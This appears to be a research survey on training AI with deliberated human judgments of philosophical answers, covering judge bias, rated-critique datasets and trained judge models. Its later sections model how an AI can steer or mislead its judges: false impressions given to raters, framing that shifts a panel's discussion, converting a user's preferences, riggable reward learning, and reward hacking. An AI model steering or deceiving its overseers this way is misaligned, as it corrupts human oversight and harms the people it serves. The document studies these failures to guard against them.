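The evidence now weighs against the strong form of the worry. Reflective people are clearly better at getting facts right and at most slightly more partisan. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand worked on many of these studies, but the German and Swedish teams, Hubeny and colleagues, and Yu and Opfer worked independently of them. Still, reflection doesn't reliably make people less biased either. A developer who recruits only judges who solve the bat-and-ball problem should expect them to notice more errors but still prefer answers they agree with.

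### Being able to reflect and actually doing it

Like the studies linking reasoning ability to utilitarian verdicts, most of this research compares different people rather than the same person before and after deliberation. The ability to think well and the willingness to do it don't always go together, and someone with both may still never have considered a particular question, such as whether death harms a pig.

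The standard measures don't cleanly separate cognitive ability from the disposition to reflect. Solving the bat-and-ball problem takes some algebra as well as a reluctance to trust one's first thought, and Kahan and colleagues define numeracy as partly a disposition. The distinction can affect the results, as it did in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity and favouritism* (2024), whose title states its main finding. Animosity isn't the same as misjudging evidence, but the finding is a reason not to assume that judges picked for general intelligence will also be fair-minded.

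To learn what deliberation does, researchers have to vary how much people think. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) reports that rushing people made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones without changing their overall readiness to believe. This suggests that time to think helps people judge factual claims, though it may not help with the kind of thought experiment on which an extra minute made no difference.

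In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Reasoning about climate change*, Bence Bago and colleagues had people evaluate arguments about global warming. Some participants did this under time pressure and while holding a pattern in memory. Those who could think freely rated the arguments more in line with their own prior beliefs about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, extra thought did not increase the influence of political party.

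Ann and Ben would behave the same way. Each might give the study a middling rating if they had no time to think, but with time each would remember what they know about pigs, and their ratings would move further apart. So a wider gap between vegans' and farmers' scores after deliberation doesn't by itself show that deliberation has made anyone more biased. It also doesn't show that the scores have become more accurate, since people who reason carefully from a false belief will apply it more consistently.

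### Choosing judges and helping them

Personal bias does less damage if the panel contains people on both sides. Suppose judges add b points to answers whose conclusions they like and subtract b points from answers whose conclusions they dislike. If a share m of the panel likes an answer's conclusion, its average score is off by

b(2m − 1)

If m is one half, the errors cancel. If 90% of the judges eat meat and b is 2 points, the evasive answer about farming gains 1.6 points and the careful one loses 1.6. A careful answer that deserved to win by 3 points would then lose by 0.2, and recruiting more judges of the same kind wouldn't change that.

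A random sample of the public would be about this lopsided, so a representative panel would not be balanced. Giving vegans and meat-eaters equal weight makes sense on the epistemic reading if their errors are about equal and opposite. Giving a small minority half the say is harder to justify on the constitutive reading. A developer could avoid some of this conflict by using the balanced panel to look for errors and the representative one for the final scores.

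Judges' character may matter as well as their opinions. According to the review article *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025), scientific curiosity and mixed feelings about an issue can counteract political bias, while political sophistication tends to accompany it. A curious person who is torn about eating meat may therefore be a better judge than a well-read campaigner on either side. Selecting judges for these traits doesn't depend on their verdicts, so it respects Rawls's rule against defining competent judges by their conclusions.

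Developers can also make the reasoning easier to follow. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people in Britain a table like Kahan's about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that people read the data far more accurately from number lines than from tables, whichever conclusion the data supported. Apparently, many people will accept an unwelcome answer if it is shown to them clearly, even if they won't work it out themselves.

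For a philosophical answer, the equivalent would be a numbered list of premises with a note on which step each one supports. This should help judges more than a general instruction to think critically, but only with the parts of an argument that can be listed this way.

### Philosophical questions tied to identity

Few questions divide people along group lines. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans aren't politically divided over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and they aren't divided over whether Wanda knows the time from a stopped clock either. But on questions such as eating meat, abortion and the existence of God, some judges will have friends, habits or a faith at stake.

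Balancing such a panel by political party probably wouldn't be enough. When Stolp and colleagues tried to predict the direction of people's bias, party identification (with age and sex) explained 28.5% of the variation, while political values explained 44.9%. Adding party to values raised this only to 46.9%. If the same holds for philosophy, a developer should ask judges about their attitude to the question itself before they see any answers.

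Warning judges about bias may not help much either, because people sometimes approve of their own bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo report this in their 2023 paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. A judge might admit that she takes arguments for killing disabled infants less seriously than the evidence alone would warrant, and think that a decent person should. She could be right if her revulsion is a response to something the arguments leave out.

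Prior beliefs also matter more here than in reading a table. If an argument is valid, the probability that all its premises are true can't be higher than the probability that its conclusion is true. A judge who is 90% sure that painless slaughter is permissible can therefore give the premises of a valid argument against it a combined probability of at most 10%, while a vegan can consistently give them 90%. The argument may change the first judge's mind about slaughter, but she could also reject a premise without being inconsistent or biased.

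So the two judges may disagree without either engaging in motivated reasoning, and asking each for a single score out of 10 would hide where they differ. A developer could ask separately whether the conclusion follows, whether the answer leaves out an important objection, and how plausible each premise is. A judge's view of slaughter may reasonably affect how plausible she finds a premise, but it shouldn't affect whether she thinks the conclusion follows.

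Planting a flaw in an argument can measure this kind of bias as well as test whether discussion helps people detect errors. The developer puts the same logical error in two arguments, one for eating meat and one against it, and gives each to a random half of the meat-eating judges. If 70% find the error in the argument against eating meat and 40% find it in the argument for it, the gap is 30 points. Repeating the test with new arguments after a week of deliberation would show whether the gap had grown. Ideally, both figures would rise and the gap would shrink. If they rose to 95% and 45%, deliberation would have made the judges better at finding errors but also more biased, since the gap would have grown to 50 points.

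## Attempts to collect and predict deliberated judgments

To train on deliberated scores, a developer must either pay people for thousands of deliberations or teach a model to predict what people would conclude after deliberating. Researchers have tried both on a small scale, mostly with questions that are easier to score than the ethics of eating animals.

### Fast and slow judgments

The first direct attempt came from Owain Evans's project with Ought. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. People answered questions with a probability. Some questions called for a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and people could search the web before answering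 these.

Each person judged each question three times. For estimates, they had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment, another 60 to revise it into a medium judgment, and another 180 to revise it into a slow one. For political claims, the stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. So people gave their slow judgments after at most about four minutes of thought for estimates, or eight minutes of research for political claims, and they didn't discuss the questions with anyone else.

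Let h(q, u, t) be the probability that person u gives on question q at stage t, where t is 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. An algorithm learns from judgments at all three stages and then predicts slow judgments it has not seen. If T is the set of question-and-person pairs in the test, and ĥ is the algorithm's prediction, its loss is the mean squared error:

L = (1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

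The algorithm has to predict what the person concluded, which can be quite different from the truth. The researchers checked how well an algorithm would do if it had every right answer and predicted that everyone would give it with full confidence. Its loss on the estimates was 0.216, worse than the 0.138 from always guessing 50%.

The best ordinary method had a loss of 0.098 on estimates, 29% lower than always guessing 50%. On political claims its loss was 0.123, only 10% lower than the 0.137 from always guessing 50%. The project aimed to use few slow judgments, so the team also hid the slow judgment for 97% of the pairs in the training data. The lowest losses then rose only to 0.112 on estimates and 0.127 on political claims.

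The team considered its dataset a failure, so this result may not show that fast judgments can stand in for slow ones. Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped, which left little change to predict. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds may all have been equally skilled. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which questions people would find hard. The most accurate method ignored the wording and used other people's answers to the same question. A reward model can't do that, because it has to score new answers that nobody has rated.

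Language models are much better than they were in 2018, so the wording should be much less of an obstacle now. But a better model doesn't help if people hardly change their minds. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks on which extra work keeps improving the answer, and responses that carry more information than a probability. They also asked researchers to rate how useful machine learning papers were for their own work. This task is closer to philosophy because it has no answer key, but too few volunteers took part for the data to be usable.

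### Rating critiques and then discussing them

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used harder material. They collected short texts defending positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics, paired them with critiques, and rated each critique from 0 to 1. They reasoned that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. For example, a utilitarian and her opponent may both think an objection to utilitarianism is serious, even though only one of them thinks it succeeds.

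They tested how far discussion changes such ratings, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and for some more time in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

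The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's average final rating. The critique's overall rating normally gets half the weight, and components such as correctness and clarity get the other half.

| Ratings | Distance from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Six raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Six raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
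| Emery Cooper, after checking alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The raters ended closer together, but the measure is partly circular because the average includes each person's own final rating. If one of four raters ends 0.20 away from the mean of the other three, she is only 0.15 away from the mean of all four. If discussion had led everyone to the same wrong rating, all the distances would have fallen to zero. The test therefore shows how well first ratings predict this group's final ratings, but not whether the group was right.

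Cooper's solitary check is the most interesting result for a developer on a budget. She reviewed most of her ratings before any discussion and before seeing anyone else's, and this closed at least 70% of the gap between her first distance and the range the group reached after discussion. Part of the gain may have come from applying the current scoring guide, since she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions. She could also compare her ratings with those of language models, though she felt this helped little.

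A second look helped here, although an extra minute had not helped people judge the case of Wanda and her stopped clock. This is probably because Cooper had a text to reread. Many of the large disagreements in the group arose because raters interpreted a text differently or guessed carelessly what share of a critique's claims were correct, and a careful rater can catch some of those problems alone.

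Three large disagreements remained after discussion. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point. The third was about an intuition. The position was that poverty does not make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. In the critique's example, one person is born without legs and another's government removes theirs at birth. The objection was that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. The raters had no further fact or inference to point to, as with judges who disagree about whether an early death harms a pig.

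Discussion also did little to change which critiques ranked higher. The researchers calculated a ranking error by comparing pairs of critiques of the same position. Only pairs in the wrong order add to the error, each by the difference between the two critiques' reference ratings. With the final averages as the reference, the raters' first ratings had errors of only 0.007 to 0.024. Since training depends on the gaps between answers' scores, using the final ratings as the reward instead of the first ones would have made little difference here.

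The sample was small, however, and the first ratings came from specialists who worked carefully, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique, so these ratings were already much closer to D than scores given at first reading. The raters also came from a small research community. A panel with more varied backgrounds, such as one of monks and ranchers, would probably have had more than three lasting disagreements, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

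### What a deliberated score costs

The test gives a rough estimate of how long a discussed rating takes. If each first rating took 10 minutes, all six people attended 7.5 hours of meetings, and the written discussion took no time, then the 274 first ratings took 46 hours and the meetings took 45 person-hours. That is about 1.7 person-hours for each of the 52 critiques, ten times as long as a single rating.

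At that rate, 10,000 critiques would take about 17,000 hours, or nearly nine people working full-time for a year. If one person spent 10 minutes rating each critique and another 10 minutes checking it later, 10,000 critiques would take about 3,300 hours.

A representative panel takes far more time. At America in One Room, 523 people had about 20 minutes for each proposal, or 174 person-hours per proposal, not counting travel and staff. That is a hundred times as much as the expert discussion took. A developer might use such a panel to audit a few dozen answers, but could not use one for every answer in training.

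### Teaching a model to predict the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model to predict the expert ratings in the critique dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, to read a position and a critique and produce a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out its reasoning. The judge's score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

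Training moved probability towards the digits nearest the human expert's rating. The researchers avoided training only on the average of the model's predicted ratings, because a model could then match a middle rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest.

On critiques it had not seen, the trained judge closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Longer training reduced the error further. In a follow-up on one split of the data, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 after training on only 262 critiques. One person could rate 262 critiques in about 44 hours, at 10 minutes each. A panel would need about 450 person-hours to rate and discuss them, at 1.7 person-hours each, which a small team could manage.

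Most of the improvement came from learning to reject weak critiques. One split's test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave 29% of these a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of 42 equally weak critiques written by people. The trained judge scored none of them that high.

The untrained model may have treated fluent, confident prose as good reasoning. A judge with this weakness would probably favour the evasive answer about farming over the careful one. But the researchers had used other judge models to choose some of the critiques in the dataset, including ones those models overrated, which may explain part of the difference.

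The gains persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not just memorized phrases. It could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem in training against this judge, with the model exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The test results can't rule this out. Even if the judge badly overrated 3% of weak critiques, a sample of 100 weak critiques would include none of the overrated ones about 5% of the time. A model that writes many thousands of answers during training would produce such cases, and the reward would make them more common.

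*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and only some have a second rater. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns mainly to predict one careful expert's judgments, including her intuitions about cases like the person born without legs.

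Noise in human ratings limits how well any model can do. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark based on the dataset scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate from the agreement between raters that an ideal judge would score about 85. If each rating is a stable judgment plus independent noise, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the stable share of the variation, so a ceiling of 0.85 would mean that about 72% of the variation is stable. In August 2026 the best models were well below the ceiling, but Cooper and colleagues expected them to start approaching it within about a year.

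### Training with little expert time

One way to limit reward hacking is to keep collecting expert feedback as the model changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and plans for alignment research. They trained each model for a while against a judge that was inexpensive to run, collected expert feedback on the model's latest outputs, updated the judge, and then repeated the process. They used a stronger language model as the expert in place of a person.

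Their analysis explains why even a rough judge can be useful at first. Let D be the expert's score and D̂ the cheap judge's prediction of it. After a small training step of size η, the average expert score changes by approximately

η · Cov(D, D̂)

where the covariance is between scores of different answers to the same question, averaged over questions. As long as it is positive, training on the prediction tends to improve the real score. But the covariance depends on which answers the model currently writes, and the agreement between judge and expert fell as training went on. This is the breakdown that Evans warned about when he discussed optimizing for quick reactions. Fresh expert feedback can restore some of the agreement.

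With a fine-tuned judge, the method gave the full benefit of direct expert scoring on research plans with a tenth of the expert samples. On stories, it gave about 80% of the benefit with as little as a twentieth of the samples, and the full benefit with a third. But direct scoring used on the order of 100,000 samples, so a tenth is still around 10,000. If each sample were a human rating made after discussion and took 1.7 person-hours, one narrow task would again take about 17,000 person-hours.

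The kind of feedback mattered as well as the amount. When the cheap judge learned from the expert's scores alone, the model began to exploit it within 200 training steps of each update. Judges that learned from the expert's written comments were much harder to exploit, and comments worked as well without scores as with them. This is a reason to record people's explanations as well as their scores when they judge philosophical answers. For example, a reward model may learn less from a judge's lowering the evasive answer from 8 to 5 than from her explanation that it never addresses whether killing the animal harms the animal. People who deliberate in groups already produce such explanations.

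Choosing more carefully what people compare can also save labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) continually updated the reward model and the policy, and used the reward model's uncertainty to pick which pairs of answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched standard training on 200,000. Ye and Benton found no benefit from picking informative samples over random ones, but they tested this only for the few examples in the cheap judge's instructions.

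Both teams used language models to simulate the people giving feedback. Deliberating groups may be harder to learn from, especially if their scores are as erratic as the mock juries' dollar awards.

### Scoring after the consequences

People can sometimes rate an AI's advice better, without thinking longer, if they first see how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can't see the specifications. If she rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, it can earn a high score by falsely telling her that a television has 8K. Their method delays the rating until a language model has simulated what she buys and whether it meets her needs.

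Let U be how well the purchase serves the customer, let b be her beliefs after the conversation, and let w be the simulator's picture of the world. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

immediate rating = E[U | b]

hindsight rating = E[U | w]

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making b too optimistic. It can't change w this way if the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

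The team trained its models on simulated feedback, then tested two of them in a study with 200 people. Ratings run from 1 to 5. True utility is −1 if the customer buys an item that fails their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable item, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
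| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings could not distinguish the two chatbots, although one served people much worse. The customers were missing one fact, and once they had it they hardly needed to deliberate.

Such a fact is rarely available in philosophy. The nearest equivalent would be to simulate the objections people would raise to an answer in a week of discussion, show them to the judge, and then ask for her score. This could work well when an objection exposes a clear omission or a bad inference. In other cases, the developer would need a simulator that can predict how people respond to arguments.

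### Simulating the deliberation itself

Language models are not yet good at predicting deliberated judgments. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models personas matched to participants in America in One Room, and asked them the poll's questions before and after they read balanced briefings. On five questions about people in the opposing party, the real participants had become slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants had, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

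The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real participants also spent a weekend talking to people they disagreed with, while the personas only read. But that difference does not easily explain another result. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, so their opinions could evidently shift a good deal without any relevant argument.

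Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models and had simulated Korean citizens discuss policy questions in groups of six. With the main model, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and the discussions looked respectful and responsive. The researchers then had the same agents speak without seeing anyone else's contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average split of opinion as when they could see them. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore did not depend on hearing one another's arguments.

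Jang and colleagues also built agents from the survey records of respondents in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents didn't reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions later changed. The team suggests using simulated discussions to find arguments and perspectives rather than to predict what the public would conclude.

The simulated citizens had no training on how real people's opinions change during deliberation, whereas the Qwen judge improved a great deal after a few hundred expert ratings. A developer is therefore more likely to predict D by training on real deliberated scores than by asking a model to simulate the discussion.

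To check that such a predictor has learned something about deliberation, the developer can hold back some real cases and compare it with the assumption that nobody changes their mind:

skill = 1 − E[(D − D̂)²] / E[(D − F)²]

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than the quick score. If quick scores typically miss the deliberated ones by 2 points and the model misses by 1, its skill is 0.75. If people's scores barely change after deliberation, as in the 2018 study, the denominator is small and even a good model may show no skill, but then the developer has little reason to pay for deliberation.

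## Formal models of an AI that can influence its judges

Even a perfect predictor of D would reward an AI for steering its judges. If an answer distorts the judges' deliberation, their later scores will reflect the distortion, and an accurate predictor will reproduce it.

### How steering earns reward

The notation D(q, a; z) makes it look as if someone could set the answer a and the deliberation inputs z separately. But the answer is one of the inputs, and it affects the others, such as what the group talks about and what it asks the experts. Let z₀ be the inputs in an undisturbed deliberation, and let z(a) be the inputs once answer a has had its effects. Training then rewards

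D(q, a; z(a)) = D(q, a; z₀) + [D(q, a; z(a)) − D(q, a; z₀)]

The first term on the right is the score the answer would get if it had no effect on the rest of the deliberation. The bracketed term is the score added by that effect. Training raises the sum, so a point gained by steering the deliberation counts as much as a point gained by answering better.

Suppose answer A would score 0.60 out of 1 in an undisturbed deliberation and answer B 0.55. B opens by presenting the ethics of eating animals as a choice between farming families and abstract theory. The group then spends most of its time on the families' livelihoods and barely discusses whether killing harms the animal. This framing adds 0.15 to B's score, so B gets 0.70 and beats A.

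RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving too far from the original model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(R(a) / β)

where π₀(a) is the original model's probability of giving the answer and R(a) is the reward. Let β be 0.05, and let the original model give A and B equally often. Training on the undisturbed scores would reduce B's share to 27%, but training on the steered scores raises it to 88%. The average deliberated score climbs from 0.65 to 0.69, which looks like progress, while the average undisturbed score falls from 0.575 to 0.556.

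The model doesn't have to intend any of this. It may have written B's opening because it was trained on many articles that begin that way. Training then makes such openings more common because answers that have them score higher. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent for this reason. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward, and it has intent if it plans how the behaviour will affect its objective. A system can also have an incentive for a behaviour and never adopt it, for example because it is too weak to discover it.

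### False impressions of an answer

One way to steer judges is to mislead them about what an answer contains. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) cite the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human approval to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people watching the video believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback on that basis.

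Lang and Forré model this with features, such as clarity, that a judge cares about. Let rᵢ be how much she values feature i, λᵢ how far the answer really has it, and εᵢ how far she believes the answer has it. Then

score she gives = Σ εᵢrᵢ

score the answer deserves by her own values = Σ λᵢrᵢ

An AI can raise the score she gives by changing ε without changing λ. But a developer who knows what she believed can sometimes correct the score. Suppose she gives 6 points to an answer that she thinks is clear and deals with the main objection, and 2 points to one that she thinks is only clear, so she values dealing with the objection at 4 points. If the first answer only seemed to deal with the objection, the developer can lower its score to 2. This works only if her beliefs vary enough between answers. If she thought every answer was clear and dealt with the objection, the developer could infer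 only that the two features together are worth 6 points to her.

The correction also assumes her values stay fixed. But an answer about eating animals may change how much she cares about an animal's life, and then the developer has to decide whether to use her old values or her new ones.

### Systems that change their own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news service that predicts what its users will click on can become more accurate by getting better at predicting, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. The shift need not be harmful, since a collision alarm that prevents crashes also causes one.

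Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. They call the incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. Developers can try to hide the incentive to change people by rewarding only immediate results, so that the learner never gains reward from a change it has caused.

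Training a learner only on immediate reward does not always stop it from acting to raise its later rewards. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. Because the learners were trained only on immediate reward, they should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training they didn't. But when the researchers trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many of the learners cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round started the next one with an advantage, so the copying favoured cooperators even though no single update rewarded them for planning ahead.

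A developer makes a similar selection by training several philosophy models and keeping the one that a standing panel rates highest. If one model's early answers made the panel more receptive to its way of arguing, its later answers would have an advantage. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the simple test, because no learner could benefit from its own earlier changes to the environment. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service.

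Krueger and colleagues want to avoid rewarding a system for changing people's preferences, without preventing good arguments or evidence from changing them. That is a reasonable aim for a news service, but a philosophy model is supposed to provide good arguments.

### Which version of the judge should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose standards can change over time. At each step the person has a cognitive state, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each state has its own reward function. An AI influences the person if these states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective gives the AI an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy for that objective does so.

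In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for being shown a conspiracy theory. If the AI shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for being shown another and −100 for being left alone. Suppose the AI acts three times, and Bob scores each action by the standards he has at that moment. Leaving him alone each time earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories each time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

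Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose standards count.

| Objective | Standards used to score each step | What it rules out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Ignoring what people want now | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Holding people to views they have given up | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
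| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Gaining by winning people over | Can lock in the starting view |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gaining by winning people over | Gives up on helping people improve their standards |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | All influence | May leave the AI little to do |
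| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the current step | Investing in future approval | Allows tricks that pay off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state the designer selects | Gaining by changing the standards | The designer must know which state is right |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach, all of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Harm by the standards of any of these states | May permit only inaction |

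The deliberated score is closest to final reward. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward because raters score an answer after reading it. A week of deliberation gives the raters' standards much longer to change. Under final reward, the AI has a reason to convert Bob even if it can act only once, because the converted Bob gives the conversion 100 points and the unconverted Bob gives inaction 10.

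The other objectives also have problems in philosophy. Initial reward would score an answer about animals by the standards the judge had before reading it, so it could penalize an answer that correctly showed her those standards were mistaken. It also doesn't prevent all influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial standards would make him a poet and keep him one. Privileged reward matches the constitutive reading of D(q, a; z\*), but someone still has to say what makes z\* ideal.

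Influence looks plainly wrong in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energized. The formal model of her case has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone therefore can't get both verdicts from a formula that uses only these. An answer that turns a meat-eater into a vegan, or a vegan into a meat-eater, could have the same structure.

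### More time to notice, more time to influence

Carroll and colleagues find that looking further ahead can make an AI's influence on people better or worse. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to raise the AI's reward. If changing someone's standards leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves them unchanged, an AI maximizing real-time reward will change them, given a long enough horizon. But a longer horizon also makes the AI account for delayed losses of reward. Clickbait, for example, is a good way to get the next click but a bad strategy once the system also accounts for users losing trust in it.

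Lengthening the judges' deliberation has similarly mixed effects. Suppose B's framing distorts its score by 0.15 at first, and each day the judges see through 30% of what remains of this distortion. Suppose they also read other AI-written material, which adds 0.01 a day that they never notice. After t days the distortion is

0.15 × 0.7ᵗ + 0.01t

It falls to about 0.075 on day 5, then rises again to 0.141 by day 14, almost back to where it started. Without the daily additions, it would have fallen to 0.001. (These figures are invented.)

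The conclusion depends on whether judges also see through the later influence. If they also discard 30% of the accumulated additions each day, the total keeps falling towards 0.01 / 0.3, or about 0.033, and longer deliberation keeps helping. So the length of deliberation matters less than whether the AI can influence the judges during it and whether they can recognize that influence.

### Learning that an AI cannot rig

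*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when an AI can learn its goals from people without being able to bias what it learns. It gives the example of a child who will take whichever career a parent recommends. Banking earns the child 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

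Let π be the AI's policy, let h be the history of what it did and observed, and let R be the standard it ends up with. The learning process is *unriggable* if the expected standard is the same whatever the AI does:

E[R | π] = E[R | π′] for all policies π and π′

This must hold at every stage of the process. It rules out pushing the result in a chosen direction on average.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the state of the world, μ, determines how likely each standard is, and the AI's history only provides evidence about μ:

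P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum is over possible worlds. This rules out any effect of the AI's actions on the standard itself. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

Suppose an AI decides whether a panel reads the farmer's memoir or the philosopher's case against farming first, and the panel's verdict becomes the standard for the AI's answers about animals. There are three possibilities:

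- The panel would reach the same verdict in either order. The process is uninfluenceable, because the AI only discovers a verdict that was already settled.
- The order may matter, but as far as the AI can tell, each order is equally likely to produce each verdict. The process is unriggable but influenceable. The AI's choice may determine the verdict, but the AI can't aim for the one it prefers.
- The AI knows that reading the memoir first will lead the panel to approve of painless slaughter. The process is riggable.

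Path dependence therefore doesn't by itself let an AI choose the verdict, because the AI must also predict which verdict each path leads to. So a procedure can be unriggable by one model and riggable by the next, even if the briefing papers and the panel stay the same.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that will play white or black at chess, depending on a coin toss, with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the goals, so that it earns a point when its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the AI has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win whether or not it reverses the goals. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses them.

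Riggable processes can also reward an AI for not consulting its judges. In a small simulated world where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without their answer, its standard gave equal weight to the careers of doctor and banker, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by that mixed standard, but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. A philosophy model could likewise score higher by keeping a question vague than by letting a panel settle it.

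In principle, a developer can make any process uninfluenceable by using the verdict people would have reached if the AI had never been switched on, but someone has to estimate that verdict. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Good reflection may require such changes, for example if judges realize halfway through that they should have heard from other experts.

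### When the answer is itself an argument

The simulator in the shopping study could evaluate a purchase without seeing the chatbot's conversation, but a judge has to read a philosophical argument to evaluate it. A good argument may well change the judge's mind.

This makes it hard to separate an answer's undisturbed score from what it gains by steering. Suppose the careful answer about farming gains 0.15 by comparing pigs to people bred to be killed. The comparison redirects the group's discussion as much as B's opening did, but it is also the answer's best argument. Removing it to find the undisturbed score would leave a different and worse answer. A developer can define z₀ only after deciding which of an answer's effects on the discussion count as part of its merit.

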